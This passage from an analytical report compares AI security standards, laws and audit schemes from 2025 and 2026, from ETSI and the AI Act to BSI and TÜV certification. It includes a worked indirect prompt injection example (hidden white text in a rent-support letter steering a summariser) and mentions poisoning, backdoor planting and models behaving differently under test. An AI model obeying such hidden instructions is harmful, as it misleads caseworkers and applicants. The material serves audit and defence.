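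Lupo and colleagues use drift as their running example. The claim is that a model keeps performing acceptably and that the company detects and deals with drift. A daily check finds a breach on two of 20 days, a success rate of 90 per cent. The threshold for the risk of undetected drift is 95 per cent, so the model fails there. But the claim needs only 90 per cent, so its signal is green, with a note of the exception. The signal is green because the company set a lower threshold for the claim than for the only risk beneath it, since there were no other tests whose results could offset the failure. Counting days also ignores severity, so a day on which half the answers were wrong counts the same as a narrow breach.

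In a second example, an invented firm runs seven tests on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, and on an agent built with it. In one test, which makes up 20 per cent of the total score, automated attacks succeed in 3 of 10 attempts. The total is 81.8 per cent and the required score is 80, so the result is "Green with Exceptions". If every attack had succeeded but the other six tests had perfect scores, the total would be exactly 80 per cent and the result would still be green. In a Common Criteria evaluation, by contrast, a product fails if there is one practical attack within the stated attack potential.

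Lupo and colleagues acknowledge that averaging can mask failures, but argue that every failed threshold creates an exception that stays visible and has to lead to repairs. This protects customers who receive the list of exceptions, but not those who see only the colour.

### Evidence from the audited company

The main objection to continuous assurance is that the evidence comes from the provider under audit, which runs the drift check, chooses the categories and keeps the logs. In the method of Lupo and colleagues, the provider's management also sets the thresholds. If the car company gets too many alarms about electric vans, it can merge the electric and diesel van categories, and the alarms will stop without anyone falsifying a record.

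Lupo and colleagues concede part of this. Their method takes each test result as given, and they assume that someone independently governs and validates the tests. They require evidence to be traceable to its source, but this does not guarantee that it is true. They suggest that future research could add ways to detect tampering.

A stronger reply is that auditors have always worked from their clients' records and know how to test them. A C5 auditor checking whether departing administrators lost their access, for example, starts from a list the company supplies. Continuous monitoring produces more records to sample, and the company can make them harder to falsify later by sending an outsider a hash of each day's log. The auditor must also examine the monitoring software, including every change to its categories and thresholds during the period. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which deals with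 audits of leading AI companies, similarly recommends automated continuous monitoring where feasible, provided that outsiders can audit the procedures and somebody oversees them.

Auditors can also gather their own evidence. Each month, the car company's auditor could send 200 new photographs through an ordinary customer account, after independent appraisers had labelled them using current repair prices. This would reveal concept drift before the invoices arrive. If the network is 94 per cent accurate, the auditor should expect about 12 errors. At 88 per cent there would be about 24, a difference that chance rarely produces. At 92 per cent there would be about 16, and the auditor could mistake the increase for chance for several months. The auditor could also include the same older photographs each month, because changed answers would suggest that the company had replaced the network without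 announcing it.

Customers could also do the monitoring. *Aival Monitor, Aival Analysis Lab*, a supplier's page about its own product on the British government's website, describes software that lets organisations track an AI product independently of its vendor. The supplier has an interest in recommending this, but the idea suits concept drift particularly well because the outcomes often reach the customer first. An insurer pays the repair invoices, so it can find out before the car company does that the network underestimates damage. But with only 100 claims a month, it would see about 8 errors instead of 6 if accuracy fell from 94 to 92 per cent. Thirty insurers together could detect such a decline much sooner, but they would have to share their outcomes with an auditor or another party not controlled by any of them or by the car company.

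## Common security requirements for AI, 2025 and 2026

Auditors need requirements to judge an AI system against, whether they examine it once or follow it for months. In 2025 and 2026, standards bodies, legislators and industry groups wrote requirements for nearly every kind of AI system. In Europe they mostly wrote new documents for AI, while American organisations added AI to existing catalogues of security controls.

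### From a British code to a European standard

In January 2025 the British government published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI. The European standards body ETSI (2025) turned it into a technical specification, TS 104 223, that April, and into a European standard, EN 304 223, in December. A technical specification needs the approval of an ETSI committee, and a European standard must also pass a vote by national standards bodies. Those bodies then had until 30 September 2026 to adopt EN 304 223 and withdraw any conflicting standards. The British technology trade association techUK reports in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* that the government plans to update its code to match. The standard's definition of end-users still mentions "the voluntary Code", meaning the British one, without explaining the term.

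The ETSI standard *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) groups 13 principles by phase of a system's life and divides them into 72 provisions.

| Phase | Principles | Provisions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 4 | 26 | Analyse threats and manage security risks |
| Development | 5 | 31 | Release hashes of model components that others receive |
| Deployment | 1 | 5 | Tell users about limitations and likely failures |
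| Maintenance | 2 | 8 | Log what the system and its users do |
| End of life | 1 | 2 | Delete data and configuration details securely |

In ETSI's drafting rules, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Of the standard's 72 provisions, 49 contain a "shall" and 23 contain only a "should", so an organisation can comply while ignoring nearly a third of the provisions. Several of those 23 are particularly important for machine learning. ETSI recommends that developers test a system after a major update as they would a new one, and that developers and operators hire independent security testers with relevant skills. Operators must keep logs, but ETSI only recommends that they search them for signs of drift or poisoning.

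The standard divides duties mainly among three groups. Developers create or adapt a model, system operators put it into service and maintain it, and data custodians control the data and the permissions to use them. Suppose an insurer runs a chatbot on a language model from an AI company. The AI company is the developer, the insurer is the system operator, and the insurer's department in charge of customer files is a data custodian. If the insurer fine-tunes the model, it becomes a developer too.

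The AI company must document where it got its public training data, and should include the web address and download time of each page. If somebody later reports a poisoned website, the company can check whether it used that site. The insurer must test the chatbot before release, repeat evaluations of the model it intends to use, and warn customers before updating the model.

This helps companies that rent models whose training data they have never seen, but a weak point is that ETSI only recommends that developers give operators their documentation. An operator that uses a poorly documented model must justify the choice in writing, for instance by stating that no other supplier existed, and share the justification with end-users.

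### Assessing one provision

Provision 5.1.2-2 requires developers and operators to ensure that their systems are "designed and implemented to withstand adversarial AI attacks" and can cope with unexpected inputs and failures. An assessor might apply this provision to the hypothetical network that sorts photographs of damaged cars. The network classified 951 of 1,000 photographs correctly without an attack, 730 when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 2 steps, and 210 when the limit was 8 steps.

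The verdict depends more on how the assessor reads the requirement than on the network. A strict assessor would fail the network, because even the weaker attack succeeded on 221 photographs that it had previously classified correctly. Almost every neural network would fail on this reading. A lenient assessor would focus on the words "designed and implemented" and pass the network despite the result at 8 steps, because the company had considered attacks and taken countermeasures.

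ETSI probably did not intend the strict reading. According to another provision, AI systems carry a higher level of risk even after an organisation has applied controls, and a third lets operators weigh the cost of controls against their own tolerance for risk. It is more workable to combine the first provision with 5.1.3-2, which requires developers to tell operators about threats they cannot resolve, and operators to tell end-users. The assessor could ask for attack results at several limits and check that the insurers know about the failures at 8 steps. But a company that never tested at 8 steps would have nothing to report, and the standard does not specify which attacks to test.

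Other provisions are much easier to assess. For the provision on hashes, an assessor downloads a model component, computes its hash and compares it with the published value, so two competent assessors would reach the same answer.

The standard refers to another ETSI document, TS 104 216, for guidance on assessment. In January 2026, techUK described that document as still in development. That month ETSI (2026) announced TS 104 008, a method for assessing conformity continuously and automatically that covers quality, safety, transparency and governance as well as security. However, automating a check of provision 5.1.2-2 would first require replacing "withstand" with a measurable criterion.

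### What Article 15 requires

Compliance with EN 304 223 is voluntary, but Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is binding on providers of high-risk systems. Their systems must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. High-risk systems include certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems for sensitive areas such as education, employment and law enforcement. The osteoporosis tool from ENISA's medical case would be high-risk if an outside body has to assess it as a medical device. The car damage network probably would not be, because the only types of insurance on the Act's list of sensitive areas are life and health insurance.

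For cybersecurity, the Act requires providers to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and "model flaws".

Nolte and colleagues criticise much of this wording. The Act sets three levels: "appropriate" in general, "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults, and "resilient" against attacks. They infer that the law is stricter about errors and faults than about attacks, perhaps because providers have more control over their own errors than over what attackers do. On that reading, the clinic that sells the osteoporosis tool would have to do more to protect against blurred X-rays than against manipulated ones.

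The word "consistently" is also unclear. Machine learning researchers often measure consistency by the variance of a metric, or how widely its values scatter around their average. Suppose one network is 88 per cent accurate in each of four months, while another improves from 90 to 92, 94 and 96 per cent. The first counts as perfectly consistent because it has no variance, even though the second is more accurate every month. A usable criterion would have to set a minimum accuracy and treat only declines in accuracy as inconsistency. The Act also does not define "lifecycle", so it is unclear whether an assessor should examine the design process as well as the finished system.

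A common measure of robustness can also mislead. Researchers often compare a model's accuracy on ordinary and on disturbed inputs, and treat a smaller difference as better. The car damage network falls from 95.1 to 73 per cent, a difference of 22.1 points. A network that falls from 70 to 60 per cent would look more than twice as robust, although it gets fewer photographs right under attack. A network that labelled every car "repairable" would show no difference. Robust accuracy, the share of correct answers under attack, avoids this problem. Nolte and colleagues add that a model can look more robust under one accuracy metric than under another, and the Act leaves the choice of metric to the provider.

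"Model flaws" has no established meaning in machine learning. A flaw in ordinary software is usually a programming mistake, but the attacks listed before "model flaws" in the Act work on models that function as designed. Nolte and colleagues would limit the term to flaws that let an attacker exploit an AI-specific vulnerability. They propose identifying these vulnerabilities by asking whether they would disappear if a program following human-written rules replaced the model.

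The test gives clear answers in simple cases. A stolen administrator's password would work just as well against the rule-based program, so that weakness is not specific to AI. Poisoned labels are specific to AI, because a rule-based program has no training labels for a bribed labeller to falsify. The test is harder to apply when a claimant uses editing software to add a crumpled wing to a photograph of a car. The photograph might also fool a rule-based program, as it might fool a human, which would make this ordinary fraud. But nobody has written a reliable rule-based program for assessing damaged cars, so nobody can say whether the photograph would fool one.

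Nolte and colleagues also conclude that assessors must examine each part of a system separately, including training data and models, before combining the results into a verdict on the whole. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre started from the whole system. If a clinic has a radiologist check every X-ray, both approaches could lead to the same favourable verdict, but Nolte and colleagues would still want a separate result for the model. That result would help if the clinic later dropped the check.

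Nolte and colleagues also found a conflict between the AI Act and the EU's Cybersecurity Act. The Cybersecurity Act's definition of a cyber threat includes accidents, whereas the AI Act classes accidents under robustness. A certificate from an EU cybersecurity scheme could therefore cover accidental failures, but the AI Act accepts it only as evidence of cybersecurity. These are legal interpretations of the AI Act, which no court has yet had to apply to a high-risk system. Nolte and colleagues want technical standards and Commission guidelines to define most of the unclear terms.

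### A draft with "objective criteria"

The European Commission asked two other standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for the AI Act. If the Commission accepts those standards, providers who follow them will be presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements. Following EN 304 223 creates no such presumption, because ETSI did not write it under that request.

CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), the draft standard prEN 18282, is meant to support the cybersecurity part of Article 15. The provider describes the system's circumstances and assets, identifies AI-specific vulnerabilities and threats, and decides which risks are relevant. The provider then selects measures, tests them and documents the results. The draft groups measures against each main type of attack under the headings prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control.

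The car company could use the draft voluntarily. It might guard against false labels by requiring a second person to approve each label (prevent) and by searching for unusual ones (detect). If it found false labels, it would stop retraining (respond), then correct them and train a new network (resolve). Requiring an appraiser to inspect every expensive claim would limit the damage from false labels that nobody had found (control).

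The draft defines some terms more broadly than usual. Data poisoning, for example, includes tampering with data that a system looks up while operating. If somebody changes an insurance policy document that a chatbot consults, the chatbot may give false answers even though its training data were clean. The definition of an adversarial example is narrower and covers only small changes to an input. It would exclude the crumpled wing, but the same chapter also covers model evasion, which the draft defines without limiting the size of the change.

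The draft prEN 18282 does not cover conventional security, so a provider also has to protect its servers and passwords by other standards. An assessor who used prEN 18282 alone would miss attacks on the surrounding IT infrastructure, the kind that practitioners reported most often in the survey cited by ENISA.

According to its scope, the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal. This is more ambitious than EN 304 223, but the introduction limits the aim to an appropriate level of resilience, with no guarantee against all attacks. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use an alternative and justify it in the technical documentation.

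The draft has a section on acceptance criteria, but according to the contents list it shares a page with two other sections on testing and the start of the next chapter. That leaves little room for separate limits for each high-risk use, such as X-ray software or recruitment tools, so providers will probably have to set measurable criteria themselves. This would still be useful if they had to do so before testing, because they could not lower the target after seeing the result. Another section covers assumptions about how much the attacker knows, which an assessor needs to interpret any attack test.

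### Later dates for high-risk systems

Nolte and colleagues report that the Commission had asked for the standards by 30 April 2025. The public enquiry on prEN 18282 did not open until 15 May 2026 and closed on 14 July, according to CEN's entry for *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026). The committee then had to deal with the comments and submit the text to a formal vote, which it had apparently not reached by early December 2026. Even after a successful vote, the Commission must accept the standard before the presumption applies.

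The delay contributed to a change in the law. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July, explains that late standards and national preparations had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The duties for high-risk systems in sensitive areas, such as recruitment, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, now apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

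The clinic therefore has until August 2028 to make the osteoporosis tool comply with Article 15. Its duties may shrink before then, because the Commission can limit individual AI Act requirements for certain products if their own legislation already gives equivalent protection. It could use this power for medical devices.

### NIST's overlays and MITRE's SAFE-AI

The US standards institute NIST publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls that federal agencies use for their IT systems. NIST is preparing control overlays for AI. Its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes an overlay as a set of controls, enhancements and guidance derived by tailoring a general baseline to a particular situation.

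The most detailed example is NIST's (2026) outline for predictive AI, which covers systems that forecast or classify. It uses two cases: predicting when machines will need maintenance and screening job applications. NIST starts from its own list of attacks on AI and selects controls from the SP 800-53 catalogue that address them. It assumes that the organisation already meets the catalogue's baseline for systems of moderate importance, then adapts the selected controls to the two cases.

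The outline covers 11 controls, five of which are already in that baseline. NIST left the requirement unchanged in all 11 and added an explanation to each. For one, it also proposed a setting that would have organisations scan for vulnerabilities at deployment, after significant changes to a model, and at intervals they choose. In its explanation of the rule that people get only the access they need, NIST extends the rule to training pipelines and AI agents, which may need their own identities. This is close to the guidance that Bezombes and colleagues recommended in ENISA's gap analysis.

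The approach saves work for agencies whose assessors already know the catalogue, but it can produce long lists of controls. NIST proposed 48 more for the same overlay, including automatic voltage controls for power equipment, which have little to do with how a model behaves.

The catalogue has no ready-made measure of a model's resistance to attack. The closest control in the outline covers quality metrics. NIST explains that these can include benchmarks for resilience against known types of attack, and that organisations are not expected to deploy a model that fails to meet them. However, each organisation defines its own metrics, so it can choose an easy target, as a provider can under AIC4.

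NIST planned to publish the first full drafts by the end of June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027. In October 2026, its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed the January outline as the latest draft. The project's new name follows an executive order of 29 September 2026 that directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST did not change documents it had already issued.

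MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, took a similar approach in its SAFE-AI framework of 2025. It linked threats from ATLAS, its public collection of attacks on AI systems, to controls in SP 800-53. It divided an AI system into its environment, its AI platform and tools, its models and its data to help assessors find the relevant controls. An assessor investigating poisoned labels would start with the threats to data and follow the links to controls on access and origin. The organisation must still decide how much poisoning a system should tolerate.

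### The AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, built its AI Controls Matrix on an earlier catalogue for cloud services, much as the BSI built AIC4 on C5. The Alliance's *AICM Implementation & Auditing Guidelines (Frameworks)* (2025) covers 243 controls and has separate advice for model providers, application providers, cloud providers, customers and companies that combine several AI services.

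Version 1.1 followed in June 2026. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance into Assessment Framework* (2026) reports that it comes with a 320-question questionnaire, mappings to six other frameworks and a new group of 13 controls for model security, including the protection of model parameters. The association describes the matrix as the first vendor-neutral framework for AI security and governance, although, at least for security, the BSI's AIC4 has been available for any provider to use since 2021.

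The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026) gives auditors step-by-step instructions for the matrix. For example, control AIS-09 requires the provider to check inputs for adversarial patterns and to filter, change or block them as necessary. The auditor's seven steps for this control include reading the documented procedures, confirming that the filters are active, checking that specialists regularly attack the system, and reviewing metrics such as the rate of detected adversarial inputs.

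The number of attacks a filter blocks is hard to interpret by itself. If a filter stops 60 attacks in May and 12 in June, attackers may have lost interest or found a way past it. An auditor can learn more by sending the filter known attacks, much as an auditor can test training data filters by planting poisoned examples.

The audit steps do not always cover what a control requires. Control IAM-18 requires the provider to restrict AI agents to the tools they need for a task. Its five audit steps for cloud providers concern users' consent and the mapping of identities between systems, and none includes a check of which tools an agent can use. This is probably an editing mistake, but an auditor who followed the steps literally could approve an agent with access to everything. The association tells auditors to apply professional judgement and adapt the procedures, which they would need to do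 for this control.

### Six wordings of one requirement

All six texts cover resistance to adversarial examples in some form.

| Text | Wording, in summary | Who sets the level | Numerical threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 304 223 | Design and implement systems to withstand adversarial attacks | Developer and operator | None |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Be resilient to attacks, with measures appropriate to the risks | Provider, subject to review by authorities or an outside body | None |
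| prEN 18282 (draft) | Prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control evasion, and test for it | Probably the provider, in acceptance criteria | None apparent |
| NIST overlay (outline) | Meet quality metrics and monitor for attempts at evasion | The organisation that uses the system | None |
| SAFE-AI | Apply existing controls linked to the threat | The organisation that uses the system | None |
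| AI Controls Matrix 1.1 | Validate, filter, modify or block adversarial inputs | The provider, through its policies | None |

The texts apply to different parts of a system, so the same product could do well under one and badly under another. If the car company put a good filter in front of its weak network, it could satisfy the AI Controls Matrix, whose control concerns how inputs are handled. Under EN 304 223, the assessor would have to judge whether the filter and network together withstand an attack. The assessor should test them together because an attacker who knows about the filter can search for photographs that fool both.

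A standard could make results comparable without setting a single pass mark for all AI systems, which would make little sense. For systems that classify photographs, it could require every provider to report robust accuracy at 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps, along with the attacks used and what the attacker knew. The car company would have to publish the 21 per cent at 8 steps next to the 73 per cent at 2, and an insurer could compare both figures with a competitor's. Language models would need different tests, because there is no agreed measure of how far an attacker has changed a question.

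## New German audit schemes, 2025 and 2026

A standard that covers every kind of AI system can hardly set a numerical threshold for how much manipulation a model must withstand. In 2025 the BSI published two narrower catalogues, one for banks and insurers and one for public authorities. It returned to a general scheme in July 2026 with a draft called A5. In November 2026, Germany's TÜV organisations announced a joint certification programme for AI systems.

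### A catalogue for banks and insurers

In 2023, the BSI issued a tender notice, *Projekt 587 TP 1*, for a contractor to develop and try out criteria and methods for testing AI systems in finance. The BSI published the resulting *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance* on 2 June 2025. It wrote the catalogue in English because it is meant to help banks and insurers throughout the EU apply the AI Act.

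Two consultancies, d-fine and iason, have published summaries under the same title. According to d-fine, the catalogue has almost 100 criteria in ten areas. Iason explains that a bank starts with a questionnaire and can then assess its own system or have an outside auditor do it. The catalogue combines questions about procedure with technical tests of robustness, data quality and IT security, according to *New BSI Criteria Catalogues*, an article by the German security consultancy usd.

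The BSI also linked the criteria to articles of the AI Act, which treats systems that judge a person's creditworthiness as high-risk. From December 2027, banks must show that such systems comply, and they can reuse their test results to do so. But the BSI's catalogue is not one of the European standards that create a presumption of compliance, so an authority could still find the results insufficient.

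The German financial regulator BaFin, not the BSI, supervises banks, and it has issued its own non-binding guidance. According to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq, BaFin expects banks to include AI systems in their existing IT governance, testing and supplier management. Both documents are therefore voluntary for banks, but the BSI's catalogue will probably matter more if BaFin's inspectors start asking for the results.

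### One robustness criterion, from question to test

A hypothetical loan model, with an invented criterion and invented figures, shows what procedure and testing can achieve together. A bank uses a model made of many decision trees to approve or refuse consumer loans. The criterion is that small inaccuracies and unchecked statements in an application must not reverse the decision.

The assessor first checks whether the bank has listed the inaccuracies it expects, limited how many decisions they may reverse, and given reasons. The bank has listed three inaccuracies. Customers round their monthly income, so the figure may be wrong by 2 per cent either way. They may misremember by a month how long they have had their job. They can also choose any of six purposes for the loan, because the bank never checks how they spend the money. The bank allows these inaccuracies to reverse at most 3 per cent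 of decisions, and its documents meet these requirements.

The assessor then takes 2,000 past applications and tries five incomes, three lengths of employment and six purposes for each. That makes 90 versions per application and 180,000 in all, which a computer can process quickly. The decision changes for 130 applications, or 6.5 per cent, so the model fails. For 90 of the 130, it changes only if the purpose does, so some customers could get a loan by writing "car" instead of "holiday".

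The bank removes the purpose from the model and retrains it. The assessor repeats the test with the remaining 15 versions of each application, and the decision now changes for 44 applications, or 2.2 per cent. The new model passes this test, but the assessor has to repeat the other tests on it.

Five incomes are enough because a decision tree changes its answer only at fixed thresholds, such as an income of 2,400 euros. An assessor with access to the model can read off the thresholds and test one income from each interval between them. This gives an exact result for those 2,000 applications, which an attack test on photographs can't do.

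An assessor who had only read the bank's documents would probably have accepted the first model. But the bank chose the 3 per cent limit and the list of inaccuracies itself, just as providers set their own targets under AIC4. This is easier to correct in a sector catalogue, because loan applications at different banks contain much the same information. BaFin or the BSI could prescribe a common list of changes and have every bank report how many decisions those changes reverse. The test would still measure only whether decisions are stable, not whether they are right.

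### Language models in public offices

The BSI's other 2025 catalogue, *Kriterienkatalog für generative KI in der Verwaltung*, covers generative AI in public administration and exists only in German. It is a non-binding guide, as usd explains, under which authorities should analyse risks, keep documentation and review their systems regularly.

The BSI had first released a general text on the subject in May 2023. In *Generative AI Models*, Alt, Ibisch and colleagues (2024) advise companies and authorities to analyse their own risks before they build generative AI into their work. The advice suits authorities that rent a model from a supplier and know little about its training, because they can still choose its tasks and assess what harm a wrong answer could do.

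Language models also require different tests. An image classifier treats a photograph only as data, but a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and can confuse the two. Suppose a housing office uses a language model to summarise applications for rent support. An applicant adds a line to their letter, in white text on a white background, telling the model to describe the case as urgent and complete. The caseworker can't see the line, but the model reads it and may follow it. This attack is called indirect prompt injection. A limit on the size of the change, like the 2 steps for photographs, would not help because one short sentence can be enough.

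Testing is also harder because language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same letter can produce different summaries. If a model follows a hidden instruction one time in ten, a single trial will miss the problem 90 per cent of the time. Ten trials will all miss it 35 per cent of the time, and 30 trials about 4 per cent.

The office could write 40 letters with different hidden instructions and run each one 30 times. Suppose the model follows the hidden instructions in 60 of the 1,200 runs, and those 60 runs are spread over 16 letters. The success rate is 5 per cent per run, but 40 per cent of the letters worked at least once. The second figure is the better measure if an applicant can resubmit the letter. Automating the test is also worthwhile, because a supplier may replace the model several times a year.

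A caseworker who reads the original application can correct a misleading summary. Regular reviews should therefore check whether staff still read the originals, as well as how the model performs.

A voluntary guide may have little effect on this. A year after the BSI's catalogue appeared, members of parliament asked the government about AI in administration (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026). They complained that an earlier answer had referred to existing laws such as the AI Act but had given no concrete criteria, internal test standards or binding limits.

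### A5, a general audit scheme

The BSI published the AI Audit and Assurance Assessment Architecture (A5) as a draft in German and invited comments until 31 August 2026, according to usd's *A5* (2026). The draft is meant for everyone along the AI value chain, including providers, operators and people who oversee AI systems. The BSI had apparently not issued a final version by early December.

The first criteria form a baseline module that does not depend on a particular technology or use. The audit method follows C5 and is based on the auditing standard ISAE 3000. An A5 audit should therefore end in an attestation rather than a certificate, probably with the same two types of report as C5.

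The biggest change from AIC4, which is for cloud providers, is that A5 allows audits of companies that use AI services. If an insurer runs a chatbot on a rented language model, an auditor working under AIC4 could examine the company that supplies the model as a cloud service, but not the insurer's own use of it. Under A5, the insurer could commission its own report, covering which customer files the chatbot can open, who reads its answers and what happens after a complaint.

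As with combined certificates, a reader with both reports should check each report's assumptions against the other's controls, because each auditor might assume that the other company filters what users type.

The table compares the two schemes. The last two entries for A5 are inferences from its method and from the general nature of the baseline module.

| | AIC4 (2021) | A5 baseline module (2026 draft) |
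|---|---|---|
| Systems | Cloud services that use machine learning | AI systems of any technology and use |
| Who can be audited | Cloud providers | Providers, operators and others along the value chain |
| Subject | Information security | Trustworthiness |
| Auditing standard | ISAE 3000 | ISAE 3000 |
| Who sets the targets | The provider | Probably the audited organisation |
| Required attack tests | Poisoning and adversarial examples | Probably general, to suit every technology |

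A module that has to fit a loan model, a chatbot and an X-ray classifier will probably leave the choice of attack tests to the organisation. Later, more specific modules might require repeated tests with hidden instructions for language models, or results at several attack limits for image recognition. The BSI could take some of these requirements from its finance catalogue, whose technical tests are already written for particular kinds of system, or from QUAIDAL for training data. A5's value for security will depend heavily on whether such modules appear.

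Auditors also need broader expertise to assess trustworthiness than to assess security alone, and their competence was already a concern under AIC4. For example, an opinion on trustworthiness may have to cover bias even where the bias does not affect security.

It is unclear whether A5 will replace AIC4, which the BSI no longer updates. A5 uses the same auditing standard and covers cloud services too, so providers have little reason to want both. But if the final A5 has only general requirements for testing, customers who accept it instead of AIC4 would lose AIC4's explicit requirement that providers attack their own models.

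The consultancy usd welcomed the draft, and its AI governance specialist Maximilian Müller argued that traditional IT security is no longer enough for AI systems. The company's article describes A5 as the BSI's first criteria and audit method for systematically assessing trustworthy AI. This is true only if trustworthiness means more than the security, robustness and data quality that AIC4 has covered since 2021. usd also has a commercial interest in the scheme, and by September 2026 it was listing A5 among the frameworks it uses for AI audits. A client audited against the draft may have to repeat part of the work when the final text appears.

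### Binding tests under German law

A5 may prove less important for high-risk systems than a national law. In March 2026 the German parliament held a hearing on a bill to implement the AI Act. According to the BSI's *Schriftliche Stellungnahme des Bundesamtes für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik* (2026), the bill would have the BSI and the Federal Network Agency, which is to coordinate supervision, jointly write binding rules for technical tests of the Act's security requirements, so that different authorities apply the same standards.

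Such rules could reduce the freedom that AIC4 and probably A5 leave to the audited company. If an authority tested X-ray software at a stated attack limit, a manufacturer would have good reason to test at that limit before selling the product. The BSI and the Network Agency would still have to choose a limit they could justify.

The BSI would also become the authority that approves assessment bodies for high-risk biometric systems. It already has experience with biometrics from many years of work on certifying fingerprint readers. Its statement to parliament does not mention A5, so it remains unclear whether the draft scheme and the binding tests are connected.

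### Three certificates from the TÜV organisations

Germany's TÜV inspection organisations presented their first joint AI certification programme on 26 November 2026 and plan to offer it regularly from 2027, according to the TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*. In a September release, *TÜV-Organisationen entwickeln Zertifizierung für vertrauenswürdige KI*, the association had promised certification from the end of 2026.

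TÜV AI.Lab, which the organisations founded in 2023, developed three modules that companies can choose separately. Hesse (2026) describes them in *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm* as follows.

| Module | What the testers do |
|---|---|
| AI Core Check | Check basic quality and safety requirements for systems that are not high-risk |
| AI Risk Coverage | Assess the risks of a particular use, and check through documents and site visits how the provider limits them |
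| AI Assurance | Also test selected properties of the system, such as resistance to unexpected inputs |

Only the third module clearly includes tests of how the system behaves. The hypothetical company that sorts photographs of damaged cars could probably obtain the first certificate, because its network is not high-risk. An inspector for the second might visit the office and confirm that an appraiser approves every correction before it enters the training data. Neither assessment would necessarily show how badly the network performs against stronger attacks.

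The third might not show this either, because a network can cope with unexpected inputs, such as blurred photographs, and still fail against a deliberate attack. It also covers only selected properties. If the company and the testers select blur and darkness, the certificate will be correct but of little use to an insurer worried about fraud. Before relying on it, the insurer should find out which properties the testers examined, at what strength, and in which version of the network.

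Demand for AI testing is also growing outside the inspection industry. *Trial, Error, Trust* (2026), an article in the German informatics society's *Das Informatik-Magazin*, responds to recent cybersecurity incidents by arguing that AI needs reliable test procedures. Tests provide weaker evidence when a model can notice them, because it may behave differently in ordinary use.

### What is known about the pilots

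The trial's three users were the software company Phnx Alpha, the Baden-Württemberg police, and CoPilot Pflege ("Pflege" means nursing care). The association reports that the pilot phase ended successfully, and Hesse adds that the experience should inform the final criteria.

It is unclear which module each of the three tried, what the testers examined and whether they found any serious faults. "Successful" could mean that the systems met the criteria, or only that the procedure was workable. The police would be a particularly interesting case because many law enforcement uses of AI are high-risk under the AI Act.

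Even three good results would be weak evidence that the criteria work. A useful certificate has to separate adequate systems from inadequate ones, so the organisations would also need to try the criteria on systems with known weaknesses. They could, for example, plant a backdoor in a copy of a pilot system and see whether the testers find it. They could also have two TÜV companies examine the same system independently. If their verdicts differed, the criteria would need to be more precise.

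Several TÜV companies compete for clients. If each used its own criteria, a client with a weak product could look for the company with the easiest test. Joint criteria help prevent this, but only if the companies interpret them in the same way, which is hard if important terms are not clearly defined.

### Testers who recommend testing

The TÜV organisations sell the service they recommend, and their association supports its case with a forsa survey of 1,009 people aged 16 and over. In it, 73 per cent considered voluntary certification and quality seals from independent bodies important. To check safety, 55 per cent would most trust independent test organisations and 6 per cent the manufacturers. These answers are evidence of a market for certificates, but they don't show that certified systems are safer. Most respondents have probably never seen what an AI test can and cannot detect.

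The association also lobbies on the EU's changes to the AI Act from the viewpoint of independent assessment bodies, according to its entry in the German lobbying register, *Evaluierung des EU-Vorschlags COM(2025) 836 (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026). In *Frontier-KI sicher gestalten*, the association and TÜV AI.Lab call for independent tests of the most advanced AI models and for a binding international safety framework. Both positions would tend to create work for test organisations.

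A manufacturer has an even stronger interest in a favourable result than a test company does, and a test company can lose clients if a product it certified fails in public. But the manufacturer normally pays for the certificate, and a failure caused by an attack may be hard to trace to a poor test. Publishing the test methods and the reasons for each limit would let outsiders check the testers' work.

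Buyers will also have to distinguish the joint programme from existing seals. TÜV Saarland's *Geprüfte KI-Anwendung* (2025) sets out the public requirements for the company's own seal. For example, the operator must monitor relevant aspects of performance and keep logs of relevant events for an appropriate period. Assessors might disagree about whether a month is long enough. TÜV AUSTRIA's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026) advertises independent certification already available through TRUSTIFAI. An advertisement for "TÜV-tested AI" could therefore refer to several different examinations.

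The TÜV organisations also face competition from outside. VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025) reports that in November 2025 the partners in MISSION KI, a German initiative on AI and data, presented a voluntary quality standard for systems below the high-risk threshold and an online testing portal. The AI Core Check is aimed at the same systems. A small company would have to decide whether customers value the TÜV name enough to justify the extra cost of an outside examination.

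### A standard for designing certification schemes

The draft standard ISO/IEC 42007 offers a high-level framework for developing conformity assessment schemes for AI systems. The ISO and IEC committee on AI is writing it with CASCO, the ISO committee responsible for the general rules of testing, inspection and certification. The public could comment on the draft until 3 November 2026, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026).

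Besides setting criteria, the designers of a conformity assessment scheme have to decide what to examine, how to examine it, who reviews the evidence, who makes the decision and what happens afterwards. Many of these choices are routine for ordinary products. For example, a laboratory can test a few kettles from a production line and assume the others are alike.

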